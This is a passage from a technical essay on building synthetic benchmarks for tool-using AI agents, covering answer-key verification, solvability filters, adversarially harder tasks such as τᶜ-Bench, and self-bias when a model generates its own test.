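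That was GPT-3.5, and newer judges are better but still fallible. *Firefly* (2026), a pipeline that generates training tasks from real online services, had people assess 50 tasks that its model judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, without telling them which were which. They checked whether the instruction was clear, whether exactly one answer was defensible and whether the tools' outputs supported every part of the recorded answer. Of the accepted tasks, 78% met all three conditions, compared with 38% of the rejected ones. The judge clearly helps, but if a builder relied on it alone, about one in five of the tasks they kept would be faulty, and they would throw away many sound ones.

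A program can check the form of the recorded calls more reliably. It tests whether each tool exists and whether each call has all the required inputs, with the right types. If a recorded call gives the refund amount as "kettle", the check finds the error, but it accepts $93 even if the correct refund is a different amount. The check is worth having because it takes almost no effort to run, but it may not remove much, since Iskander and colleagues found no errors of form even in ChatGPT's data.

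A task's rules about the form of an answer can conflict with its answer key. *VerifierBench* (2026) excludes five BFCL tasks because their stated rules and answer keys differ on whether an agent may omit inputs that have default values. An agent that follows the stated rules could fail such a task.

### Running the solution

Running the gold sequence on the starting database is a stronger check. It catches references to orders that don't exist, bookings on flights without seats, and calls made in a sequence that can't work. If the run succeeds, the builder knows that the recorded end state is reachable.

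But a solution can run without errors and still be wrong, like the program that cancels Dana's lamp. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a program replayed every recorded solution, and a model decided the cases where the replay was inconclusive. The builders also carried out a human review, which found the 101 tasks that needed correction.

The run also depends on the quality of the tools. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 73,883 tools that have descriptions but no working code. When an agent calls one, a language model reads the description and the current state and writes the response. To build a task, a model proposes a chain of tools. For each tool, it writes a small task and records the correct call, and an agent attempts the task. If the agent makes that call, the tool's response updates the state and the next small task begins. At the end, a model summarises the chain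 as one request.

Castellani and colleagues checked 200 simulated responses by hand and found 94% correct. They also simulated 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are real programs, and the simulation matched the programs in 151 of 161 calls (94%). In a further 498 cases, the state already contained the expected answer, and 98% of the responses were correct.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each response is correct with probability 0.94 and errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are correct is

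0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

At 97%, the combined figure for the 698 responses, it is still only 0.74.

The loss is probably smaller than the first calculation suggests. Many of the hand-checked calls were deliberately faulty, meant to confuse the simulator, whereas a gold sequence contains valid calls. The errors also came from only 6 of the 20 ACEBench tools, so a task that avoids those tools is much less likely to contain an error. Castellani and colleagues filter out unreliable tools with a model judge that was right in 680 of 698 cases. Even so, a builder who uses simulated tools for a benchmark should measure errors over whole tasks, because a per-call rate understates the risk in long tasks.

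One of their example tasks shows two further problems. A shop takes back two items with defective screens, and the recorded end state contains a restocking number that the simulated tool presumably made up. If the simulator makes up a different number when an agent is tested, an exact comparison of end states would fail an agent that did everything right. The request also tells the agent to put the defective items back into stock and to refund a customer who asked for an exchange. The recorded calls carry out these instructions, so neither a check of their form nor a successful run would reveal that the request itself is odd.

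### Having another agent attempt the task

If an agent that hasn't seen the full solution reaches the recorded end state, the request probably contains enough information. In TASTE, the verifier gets a list of the correct calls in random order with some inputs hidden. For Dana's task, one line might be `issue_refund(order=?, amount=?)`. The verifier has to work out the order and get the hidden inputs from the simulated user and the database.

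The hints keep the verifier from removing too many tasks from the benchmark merely because they are hard, but they can also hide a fault in a task. Suppose Dana's instructions never mention the money. If the shop's rules didn't require a refund, an agent in the real test would have no reason to issue one, but the verifier may issue one anyway because `issue_refund` is in its list.

Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on tasks from τ²-Bench. They counted a task as valid if τ-Bench Verified had left it unchanged, and as invalid if τ-Bench Verified had corrected it by changing an action or largely rewriting the instruction. Precision is the share of accepted tasks that are valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks that the verifier accepts.

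| Domain | Tasks | Invalid | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Retail | 86 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Keren and colleagues conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid. That holds for a set like this one, in which most tasks were valid before the check. Precision depends on the share of candidates that are invalid, so the same precision can't be assumed for new candidates.

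The verifier's 97% precision on the retail tasks comes largely from how few of them were invalid. It accepted 83% of the 77 valid tasks, or about 64. Since those made up 97% of all the tasks it accepted, it must also have accepted about 2 of the 9 invalid tasks, or about 22%.

Let b be the share of candidates that are invalid, r the share of valid tasks that pass and f the share of invalid tasks that pass. Then

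precision = r(1 − b) / (r(1 − b) + f × b)

If half of the newly generated tasks were invalid, about 41.6 of the 50 valid tasks and 11.1 of the 50 invalid ones in every 100 candidates would pass. Precision would fall to 0.79, so about one in five accepted tasks would be invalid.

The airline result looks better because none of the 8 invalid tasks passed, but 8 is a small sample. If the verifier accepted invalid tasks with probability f, it would reject all 8 with probability (1 − f)⁸. This falls to 5% when f is about 0.31, so the data are compatible with a pass rate for invalid tasks of up to about 31% at the 95% confidence level. The next table gives the resulting precision for different shares of invalid candidates.

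| Invalid candidates | Precision, retail estimate (f = 0.22) | Precision, airline upper bound (f = 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The retail estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 2 passes out of 9. The true pass rate could be as high as 55%, and at that rate precision would be only about 0.60 if half the candidates were invalid.

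The faults may also be of different kinds, because people wrote the tasks that Gemini-3-Flash checked in the test, whereas in TASTE it also writes the base tasks. It may accept its own misreading of a rule more often than someone else's. A better test would have people label a few hundred newly generated candidates without seeing the verifier's verdict, and would report f separately from precision.

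Keren and colleagues inspected the 15 finished tasks that no tested agent had solved and found all of them valid. This is reassuring, because any impossible task would be among those 15. But the inspection left out the other 263 tasks, where an agent could have passed by making the same mistake as the answer key. Such an error raises scores, so checking only the unsolved tasks won't reveal it.

### Proving that two sets of rules agree

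An attempt at a task tests one path through it, while a formal proof can cover all paths up to a certain length. MANTRA, the method by Anand and colleagues that generates tasks from procedural manuals, uses such proofs. Each scenario has a list of checks on the agent's calls instead of a gold sequence. A check can require a call, forbid one, or require one call to come before another. The checks allow for several valid routes, and they can test refusals, for example by forbidding a call to `issue_refund`.

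GPT 5.4 writes the checks. Separately, it reads the same part of the manual and writes what Anand and colleagues call a world model, a formal description of what must be true before each tool call and what the call changes. A program translates the checks and the world model into logical conditions and gives them to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which tries to find values that satisfy all of the conditions or to prove that none exist.

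The first query looks for a sequence that the checks accept but the world model forbids:

C ∧ Post ∧ Background ∧ ¬Pre

C stands for all the scenario's checks. Pre contains the conditions for calling the tools that the checks mention, Post contains the effects of those calls, and Background contains the rules for all other tools. The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

Suppose the shop's manual says that staff must cancel an unshipped order before refunding it. If the checks require both calls but don't enforce their order, Z3 will find a sequence where the agent refunds first. A model then decides whether the checks or the world model need repair, a program makes the change, and Z3 searches again, for up to five rounds.

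The second query looks for checks that are too strict. For each check c, it asks whether the world model W allows a sequence that satisfies every other check and violates only c:

W ∧ (all checks except c) ∧ ¬c

If c requires the agent to open Dana's lamp order, Z3 will find a valid sequence without that step and flag c. But Z3 can also flag good checks. The manual doesn't require the shop to cancel a kettle order that nobody has asked it to cancel, so Z3 may flag the check that the agent cancels it. A model decides which flagged checks to remove, so this half of the procedure still depends on a model's judgment.

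If the first query has no solution, Z3 has proved that no sequence of up to 16 calls can pass all the checks and still violate a formalised condition for the tools they mention. No number of successful attempts could establish that. But the proof covers only two texts by GPT 5.4, not the manual. If both texts omit a cancellation fee that the manual sets, they agree and the proof still succeeds. Anand and colleagues say that the method does not certify compliance with the original document. It can also miss violations that need more than 16 calls.

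The pipeline generated 703 scenarios in six domains, and 297 passed automatic validation. Anand and colleagues inspected all 297 and removed 12, mostly for practical reasons such as a check that required an exact wording. They found no case in which the checks and the world model shared an invented rule. This is good evidence that writing the rules twice catches most errors, even when one model writes both. However, the evidence depends on the inspectors noticing shared misreadings, and an ambiguous rule in the manual could mislead them too.

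### Linking problems with known answers

Builders can avoid much of this work by starting from problems that already have verified answers. *ArbiGraph* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) links such problems into larger tasks. The problems include mathematical exercises with answers computed by a program, and short Python functions whose output the agent has to predict.

The obvious way to link two problems is to use the answer to one as the input to the next. This often requires a conversion, which can hide errors. If the second problem needs a whole number, answers of 6.8 and 7.1 both round to 7, so an agent that got the first problem wrong still starts the second with the correct input.

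ArbiGraph links problems without converting them. A problem can depend on earlier ones, and the agent has to report its answers to those before it gets the input. A tool returns the intended input if all the reported answers are correct. Otherwise, it returns another valid input, chosen so that its verified answer differs from the intended one. An agent that correctly solves the wrong version therefore still fails the check. The links can form any graph without cycles, and no model has to write a story or work out a new answer key.

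This also makes it possible to separate the difficulty of a long task from the difficulty of its parts. If errors were independent, the chance of success would be the product of the success rates on the final problem and all the problems it depends on:

q = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

On chains of 18 mathematical problems, Qwen3.8-27B solved 31.3%, compared with the 73.7% expected from its results on the problems alone. Averaged over mathematics and Python and three arrangements of the problems, the shortfall was 35.6 percentage points for Qwen, 45.0 for Gemma-4-31B-it and 11.0 for GPT-OSS-120B. A wrong answer key is unlikely to explain this, because each problem has the same key alone and in the chain, so an error in it would lower both figures.

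Golikov and colleagues get these reliable keys by giving up much of what the shop benchmark is meant to test. The links between problems are artificial, the agent doesn't have to interpret a customer's wishes, and no policy limits what it may do. The results are good evidence of how well an agent keeps track of earlier answers over a long task, but they provide little evidence of whether it would notice that Dana can still cancel her kettle but not her lamp.

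## Keeping solvable tasks and making them harder

Scores can mislead even when every answer key is right, because they also depend on which tasks the builder keeps and how hard the builder makes them. Many pipelines discard tasks that a model fails to solve, which makes the benchmark easier. Some then rewrite the remaining tasks to make them harder.

### Three solvability filters

When a model fails a new task, the task may be broken or it may just be hard. The two cases are hard to distinguish automatically, so most pipelines discard or replace the task. Their rules differ in how many hard tasks they keep.

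*Agent-World* requires two successes in five attempts. If the test agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that the task stays is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

This is 81% for a task the agent solves half the time, but only 8% for one it solves one time in ten.

In TASTE, the verifier has two attempts to reach the recorded end state, and its hints hide 30% of each call's inputs (rounded up). If a task fails, a model tries to repair it, and then the pipeline regenerates it. After repeated failures, the pipeline switches to a similar tool sequence, so the filter can also change which sequences the benchmark tests.

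*TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about web pages, PDFs and images, mainly for training agents. It begins with atomic tasks, which need a single tool call. An agent gets about three steps to answer each question, and a model without tools also tries to answer it. A judge model gives 2 points for an answer that matches the recorded one, 1 point for an answer that contains it along with valid extra details, and 0 otherwise. *TaskCraft* keeps the task only if the agent scores strictly higher than the model without tools. This removes questions that the agent can't answer and most questions that need no tools. However, it also keeps a question if the model without tools knows the answer but adds a detail, scoring 1, while the agent's answer matches and scores 2.

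Shi and colleagues tried different prompts for the generator and chose the ones with the highest pass rate, which raised the share of atomic tasks that passed from 54.9% to 68.1%. This saves computing, but it also steers the generator towards questions that this particular agent can answer.

TaskCraft then builds longer tasks from the atomic ones. Models check these longer tasks by reading them, and no agent has to solve them, so the pipeline can produce tasks too hard for its own agent. However, this check is weaker than requiring an agent to solve each task. When people reviewed 48 of the extended tasks, they judged 82.3% to be valid extensions.

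### What a filter does to the gap between agents

Suppose a pipeline generates 1,000 valid tasks, 500 easy and 500 hard. A verifier without hints solves 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and the builder keeps only the tasks the verifier solves. Two agents then take the test. Both solve 95% of the easy tasks, but agent A solves 70% of the hard ones and agent B only 30%.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
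|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 500 | 450 |
| Hard tasks | 500 | 100 |
| Share of hard tasks | 50% | 18% |
| Agent A's score | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| Agent B's score | 62.5% | 83.2% |
| Gap in points | 20 | 7.3 |

Agent A is still more than twice as good at hard tasks, but the two agents look similar on the filtered benchmark. With 100 tasks, the gap between them would shrink from a little over three standard errors to about one and a half, so it could easily go undetected on a small benchmark.

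Giving the verifier more attempts helps only if few of them have to succeed. If the attempts are independent, requiring two successes in five would keep 26% of the hard tasks, for a gap of about 8 points. Requiring one success in five would keep 67% of them, for a gap of about 16 points. But a single success can be a fluke, which is a good reason to require two.

The example assumes that the verifier's failures are unrelated to the agents' failures within each group. If agent B tends to fail on the same tasks as the verifier, the filter removes many of the tasks that B would have failed, and B's score rises further. A solvability filter therefore tends to favour agents that resemble the verifier.

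Builders can reasonably reply that a verifier with hints can confirm tasks it couldn't solve alone. If hints raised the pass rates in the example to 98% and 80%, 490 easy and 400 hard tasks would remain, and the gap between the rates would be 18 points. TASTE's results support this reply. Its verifier, Gemini-3-Flash, had hints when it checked the tasks. When it took the finished test without them, it passed only 34% to 61% of the tasks, depending on the domain and the simulated user, so the benchmark contains many tasks that its verifier can't reliably solve unaided.

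Hints may not remove the whole effect. TASTE's verifier rejected some valid human-written tasks even with hints, and Keren and colleagues don't report whether these were the harder ones. A builder can check by having people review a sample of the rejected tasks.

### Ways of adding difficulty

*Agent-World* makes the work harder with longer tool sequences, more conditions, and requests that hide the tools and the steps. Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro tried each finished task ten times and solved most of them only once and some not at all. A task this hard for the test agent would rarely have passed the two-in-five filter, so the test agent may be better at these tasks than Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, or the tasks may have become harder after the filter. The second explanation fits the pipeline's description, which places the rewriting after the filter. If the builders didn't repeat the filter, there is no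 evidence that the final wording still leads to the recorded answer, and some of the unsolved tasks may be broken.

TASTE adds difficulty mostly through the simulated user and the database. Its base tasks are deliberately easy, with a user who goes through the gold sequence step by step and supplies every detail. Gemini-3-Pro then makes each task harder in three model calls:

1. It plans the tricks, with at least one for every tool call that changes the database. A catalogue offers patterns such as giving false information that the database contradicts, demanding something the policy forbids, and withholding details.
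2. It adds decoy records, which resemble the right record but differ in a way that rules them out.
3. It rewrites the user's instructions to include the tricks.

The gold sequence and its inputs stay the same, and the verifier tests the new version. If that version keeps failing, the pipeline tries a milder rewrite and finally goes back to the base task.

In Dana's case, the decoy could be a second kettle order that has already been delivered. Dana asks the agent to cancel "my kettle order", insists that she means the delivered one, and claims that someone on the phone promised her $60. The agent has to find both orders, explain that it can't cancel the delivered one, cancel the other and refund $39. The rewriting instructions require the user to give in eventually when the agent is right, so a careful agent can still succeed.

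In the base version of one airline task, a passenger gives both of his reservation numbers and the flights he wants. In the harder version, the agent has to look up the reservations, one of which is easily confused with another booking. The passenger also insists on using a credit card that isn't in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50.

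Keren and colleagues compared Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 as rewriting models by testing two agents on the airline and retail tasks. Success rates were 36–55% lower than on the base tasks when Gemini 3 did the rewriting and 16–37% lower when GPT-5.2 did it, so they chose Gemini 3. But success rates alone don't show whether Gemini 3 wrote better tricks or less reasonable tasks.

### How far the scores fell

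The finished benchmark is called τᶜ-Bench. Keren and colleagues compared it with τ-Bench Verified, the corrected human-written tasks, using 11 pairings of six agents with two simulated users. Scores were lower on τᶜ-Bench in 31 of the 33 combinations of pairing and domain. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the agents passed, with τ-Bench Verified first.

| Domain | Simulated user | Gemini-3-Flash as agent | GPT-5.2 as agent |
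|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 (−53%) | 0.57 → 0.49 (−14%) |
| Retail | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.88 → 0.44 (−50%) | 0.92 → 0.59 (−36%) |
| Telecom | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.90 → 0.55 (−39%) | 0.55 → 0.44 (−20%) |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 → 0.56 (−32%) | 0.58 → 0.34 (−41%) |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 0.87 → 0.55 (−37%) | 0.69 → 0.61 (−12%) |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 0.94 → 0.61 (−35%) | 0.62 → 0.47 (−24%) |

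These drops don't come from the tricks alone, because the new tasks also have longer tool sequences.

Lower scores also don't necessarily separate agents better. τᶜ-Bench widened the gap between the best and worst agent in only one of the six combinations of domain and simulated user (airline with Gemini-3-Flash as the user, from 23 to 51 points). The gap stayed the same in one and shrank in four. The lower scores do leave future agents more room to improve, which matters for a saturated benchmark.

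### Were the tasks fitted to one model's weaknesses?

Gemini-3-Flash wrote and verified the base tasks. Its score fell by more percentage points than GPT-5.2's in all six rows, and by a larger percentage in five of them. This might be because the tasks target weaknesses specific to Gemini models.

We can't settle this from the table, partly because the two agents had different starting scores. Gemini-3-Flash started higher in five of the six rows, so its score could fall further. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 is a fairer comparison. On the airline tasks with Gemini-3-Flash as the user, both agents started at 0.72, but Claude-Sonnet-4.6 fell only to 0.64 while Gemini-3-Flash fell to 0.34. Different starting scores therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Claude-Sonnet-4.6 cost about six times as much per task, and it may be better at long tasks with difficult users, regardless of who writes the tasks.

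A more serious problem is that Keren and colleagues didn't rerun the whole pipeline with another generator. They compared rewriting models, but acknowledge that they haven't established the effect of changing the generator and the verifier. If GPT-5.2 served as generator, verifier and rewriter, and its score then fell further than Gemini-3-Flash's, that would be good evidence of fitting. If Gemini-3-Flash's score still fell further, it would be more likely that the model handles such tasks less well. Measuring self-bias would also require this comparison, because two effects may otherwise partly cancel out. A Gemini verifier tends to favour Gemini agents, while a Gemini rewriter might unintentionally find the tricks that work on them.

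A smaller experiment avoids the problem of different starting scores. Keren and colleagues adapted TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 base tasks, and Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 were the target models when the tasks were made harder.

| Agent | Role | Original AppWorld tasks | Base tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Target | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
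| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | Target | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not a target | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | Not a target | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

Scores fell by 32 points on average for the targets and by 27 for the other two agents, so most of the added difficulty carried over to agents that weren't targets. The targets' larger drop is what one would expect if the tasks were fitted to them, but the difference amounts to two or three tasks out of 50 in a single run and could easily be chance.

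The table also shows that DeepSeek-3.1 was far behind the other models on the 24 original tasks, level with them on the base generated tasks, and close to them on the harder ones. Making the generated tasks harder therefore didn't bring back the difference seen on the original tasks, whatever ability it reflected.

### Earlier tests built to make models fail

The same fairness problem arose before anyone generated agent benchmarks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied adversarial filtering. This method uses simple classifiers to predict the answer to each question from the internal representation of a model, called the adversary, and removes the questions the classifiers usually get right. They repeated this with 18 adversaries on four sets of language questions.

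When a stronger model was used as the adversary to filter questions, the remaining questions were harder for every model. On one set, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary. Nearly every model ranked lower when it was the adversary, usually by several places, and none ranked higher. Human annotators also agreed least on the questions that remained, so comparisons between models depended heavily on disputed answers.

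Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the adversary, meaning the model used to filter out tasks it can solve. Gemini-3-Flash wrote and verified the τᶜ-Bench tasks, so its large drop is also a poor headline figure for their difficulty, even though nobody removed the tasks it solved. The drops of unrelated models are better evidence.

In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) made 23 reasoning tasks harder until two reference models from the Gemini family scored below 70% on each. One task asks whether a logical expression is true. Making the expressions longer had no effect, because the reference model wrote them as a line of Python code. The researchers then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". They note that if the reference model hadn't used code, they might have stopped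 earlier and left the task too easy for models that do.

The tasks were mostly hard for other models too. OpenAI's o3-mini scored above 70% on only 4 of the 23. Still, Kazemi and colleagues warn that the choice of reference models biases the test towards certain kinds of failure, and that it may not be possible to compare the reference models fairly with others. They expect newer versions of the reference models to resolve this, which is plausible only if the new versions don't share the old ones' weaknesses.

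This kind of unfairness can also be deliberate. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) aims to reword multiple-choice questions so that one chosen model fails while others still answer correctly.

Selecting for failure can also fill a test with errors, because models usually "fail" a question whose recorded answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models fail all of these but only 20% of the sound ones. If the builder keeps only what the models fail, the share of wrong keys rises to

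0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, used this kind of selection. It kept an exact-answer question only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later confirmed 668 of the questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30–40 points higher on the questions with a faulty problem or answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) separately checked 99 physics questions and found 16 with a wrong or physically impossible reference answer. Selecting questions that models got wrong is one likely cause of these errors. Another is that very hard questions are also hard for people to check.

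TASTE is less exposed to this problem because a rewritten task still has to pass the verifier. Builders who keep tasks because agents fail them will collect broken tasks if they have no such check. But a strict check without hints will reject the hard tasks too.

Adversarial tests can also be noisier. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared HellaSwag, whose wrong options were chosen to fool weaker models, with MMLU, which has ordinary exam-style questions. Between training runs of the same model, HellaSwag's results varied about three times as much as MMLU's, even after adjusting for difficulty. But the comparison used a single small model, so the size of the effect may not apply to agents.

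### Ability or patience?

Keren and colleagues argue that real requests are ambiguous, change over time and are sometimes adversarial. Many of their tricks test abilities that a shop needs from an agent. An agent makes a real mistake if it cancels the wrong kettle order because it never looked at both orders, or if it pays Dana $60 because she says someone promised it.

But the tricks are much more frequent than in ordinary conversations. The rewriting instructions call for two or three in a short task and five to seven in a task with 11 or more calls. Few customers misstate their membership level, their credit card and the number of people travelling with them in a single conversation. Each task is pass or fail, so mishandling one trick fails the whole task. An agent that handles each trick correctly 95% of the time would get through six with probability 0.95⁶, about 74%, and so fail about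 a quarter of such tasks. In a shop where one customer in ten tries a single trick, the same agent would fail for this reason in only 0.5% of conversations.

The tricks don't necessarily require more planning either. In the harder version of the airline task, the passenger still makes requests one at a time, largely in the order of the gold sequence. The agent has to check his claims and stay firm, but it seldom has to work out what to do next. A low score on such tasks is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness or giving in to pressure than of poor planning.

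A builder can make tasks harder without making users behave oddly. Averaged over the agents, scores on τᶜ-Bench were 13–20 points lower on tasks with long gold sequences than on those with short ones. In the airline and retail domains, scores were 16–31 points lower on tasks with a high share of calls that change the database. These differences may partly reflect the tricks, since longer tasks contain more of them and every call that changes data gets at least one.

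Keren and colleagues compare only the base tasks with the fully rewritten ones, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from agents picking the wrong record and how much from agents failing to handle the uncooperative user. A builder could separate these causes by testing agents on four versions of each task: the base version, one with decoy records, one with an uncooperative user, and one with both.

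## Whether a benchmark favours the model that generated it

Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on a benchmark it generated. It is hard to spot on a leaderboard because a high score for the generator could also mean that it is a good model.

### Measuring self-bias

Comparing a model's raw scores on a generated and a human-written benchmark doesn't reveal self-bias, because one of the two may simply be easier. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same benchmark:

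R(M | benchmark) = score of M / average score of the reference models

The bias towards model M of a benchmark written by generator G is then

B(M | G) = R(M | benchmark by G) − R(M | human-written benchmark)

and M's self-bias is B(M | M). Suppose a model scores 72% on its own benchmark and 66% on a human-written one, and the reference models average 60% on both. Its relative scores are 1.2 and 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1, or 10% of the average reference score.

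Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, then tested all seven on every benchmark. Each question had one right answer, and the models had no tools. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The seven models also served as the reference group, so their relative scores on any benchmark average exactly 1. If one model's relative score rises, the average of the others must fall, and a benchmark that inflated all seven scores by the same proportion would show no bias.

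The human-written benchmarks are an imperfect baseline too. A statistical test suggested that two of the seven models had been trained on the mathematics benchmark and four on the other one. Such training raises a model's score on the human-written questions, which hides some of its self-bias and exaggerates that of the other models.

To find out where self-bias comes from, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the benchmark at a time:

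- For wrong labels, the model supplied the answers to human-written questions.
- For question domain, the model wrote the questions, and someone else reworded and answered them.
- For language style, the model reworded human-written questions and the human answers stayed.

| Source | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
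| Language style | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. That sum is larger than the self-bias measured directly, so the effects must overlap and the shares are only rough. But wrong labels account for the largest share by a wide margin in both subjects.

OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the models' questions, because human annotation would have been too expensive. If o3-mini got an answer wrong, any model that made the same mistake got credit for it, so the figures for question domain are the least certain. The wrong-label figures don't depend on o3-mini, since they come from comparing a model's answers with the original human ones. These figures may still be too high for a fully generated benchmark, because a model probably makes more mistakes on difficult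 human-written questions than on questions it wrote itself.

### How a wrong answer key rewards its author

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 tasks. The generator and a peer model each match the key on 90% of the other 90 tasks, which gives each of them 81 points. On the 10 faulty tasks, the generator repeats its own error 80% of the time, and the peer happens to make the same error 10% of the time. The generator scores 81 + 8 = 89 points, and the peer scores 81 + 1 = 82 points.

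The peer may be the better model. If each model was correct on every faulty task where its answer differed from the key, the generator's true accuracy would be 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83 and the peer's would be 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The generator would then be seven points less accurate than the peer, even though the benchmark shows it seven points ahead.

When the two models do equally well on the sound tasks, the generator's lead is

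w × (r_G − r_P)

where w is the share of wrong keys, and r_G and r_P are how often the generator and the peer match a wrong key. With the same rates as above, a benchmark with 2% wrong keys would give the generator a lead of only 1.4 points.

Yuan and colleagues prove that a group of models can't lose by labelling their own tests, on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y to a question. If the model labels the question and later answers it, the two answers match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)². Averaged over T models, this exceeds the match rate between a randomly chosen labeller and a randomly chosen test-taker by

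(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

On average, models match their own labels at least as often as a labeller and test-taker picked independently at random match each other, because the difference between the two rates is a sum of squares, which can't be negative. Suppose one model would refund $39 with probability 0.8 and a second would do so with probability 0.4, and both would otherwise refund $34. The two models match their own labels 60% of the time on average, but a random labeller and a random test-taker match only 52% of the time. The advantage disappears when the probability of each answer is the same for all models, even if the answer they all prefer is wrong.

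Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for scoring other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company. More accurate models scored too low, because they were marked wrong when they correctly answered questions that the key had wrong. A benchmark with such a key is therefore least reliable for agents better than the model that generated it, which are often the ones a builder most wants to test.

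### When the generator also judges the answers

Translation has no single correct answer, so a model often both writes the test and judges the results. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish), and all three models translated them into English.

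The researchers define bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. Since 1 is the best rank, a negative bias means the model favours itself. To measure only the effect of writing the texts, they scored the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic metric unrelated to the three models. They measured only the effect of judging by having the models judge translations of human-written texts.

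| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When a model both wrote the texts and judged, it ranked itself first. Claude Opus 4 had the best average rank on its own benchmark (1.12) and the worst on each of the others (1.56 and 1.78). Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and judging compound, because every model showed a larger bias when it did both than when it only wrote. Gemini and GPT-4.1, however, showed an even larger bias when they only judged. The texts differed, so these results aren't strictly comparable, but most of the bias seems to come from judging.

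The bias appeared even though the instructions set a topic, style and length for each text to keep the texts varied. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled another model's texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same phrase, and Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at cleaning up these repetitions when translating. The bias from writing was smaller in the most varied quarter of each model's texts than in the most repetitive quarter: −0.17 compared with −0.24 for Gemini, −0.20 compared with −0.30 for GPT-4.1, and 0.05 compared with −0.21 for Claude.

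Self-bias was smaller in better-resourced languages. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, their self-bias when doing both jobs ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, compared with −0.16 to −0.62 when they wrote Bemba or Aymara texts for translation into English. In a second experiment with chatbot prompts in English, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 scored −0.21, similar to its −0.22 in Bemba. Most agent benchmarks are in English, so their self-bias is probably smaller than the large effects found for Bemba and Aymara.

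Xu and colleagues also found that models wrote texts that were easier to translate when they had to supply a reference translation with each one. Gemini's error score for Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while Claude's hardly changed (4.07 to 3.89). A generator that has to write a task and its solution together might similarly choose tasks it can solve.

### Which effects could carry over to agent tasks

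None of these experiments involved tools, so applying them to agents is a matter of inference.

Running the recorded calls should remove much of the wrong-label effect, but not where the generator chose a wrong input that runs without an error, such as a refund that ignores the shop's $5 cancellation fee. The generator's remaining advantage depends on how many answer keys with such inputs pass the checks. At the rates in the earlier example, it would be about two points if 3% of the keys had them.

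The choice of situations is likely to matter more, since running the solution doesn't correct any bias in that choice. Even when a program picks the tool sequence, the generator still writes the story. If it associates refunds mainly with cancellations, the benchmark may include no customer whose parcel was stolen, and an agent that handles such cases badly because of the same association won't score lower for it.

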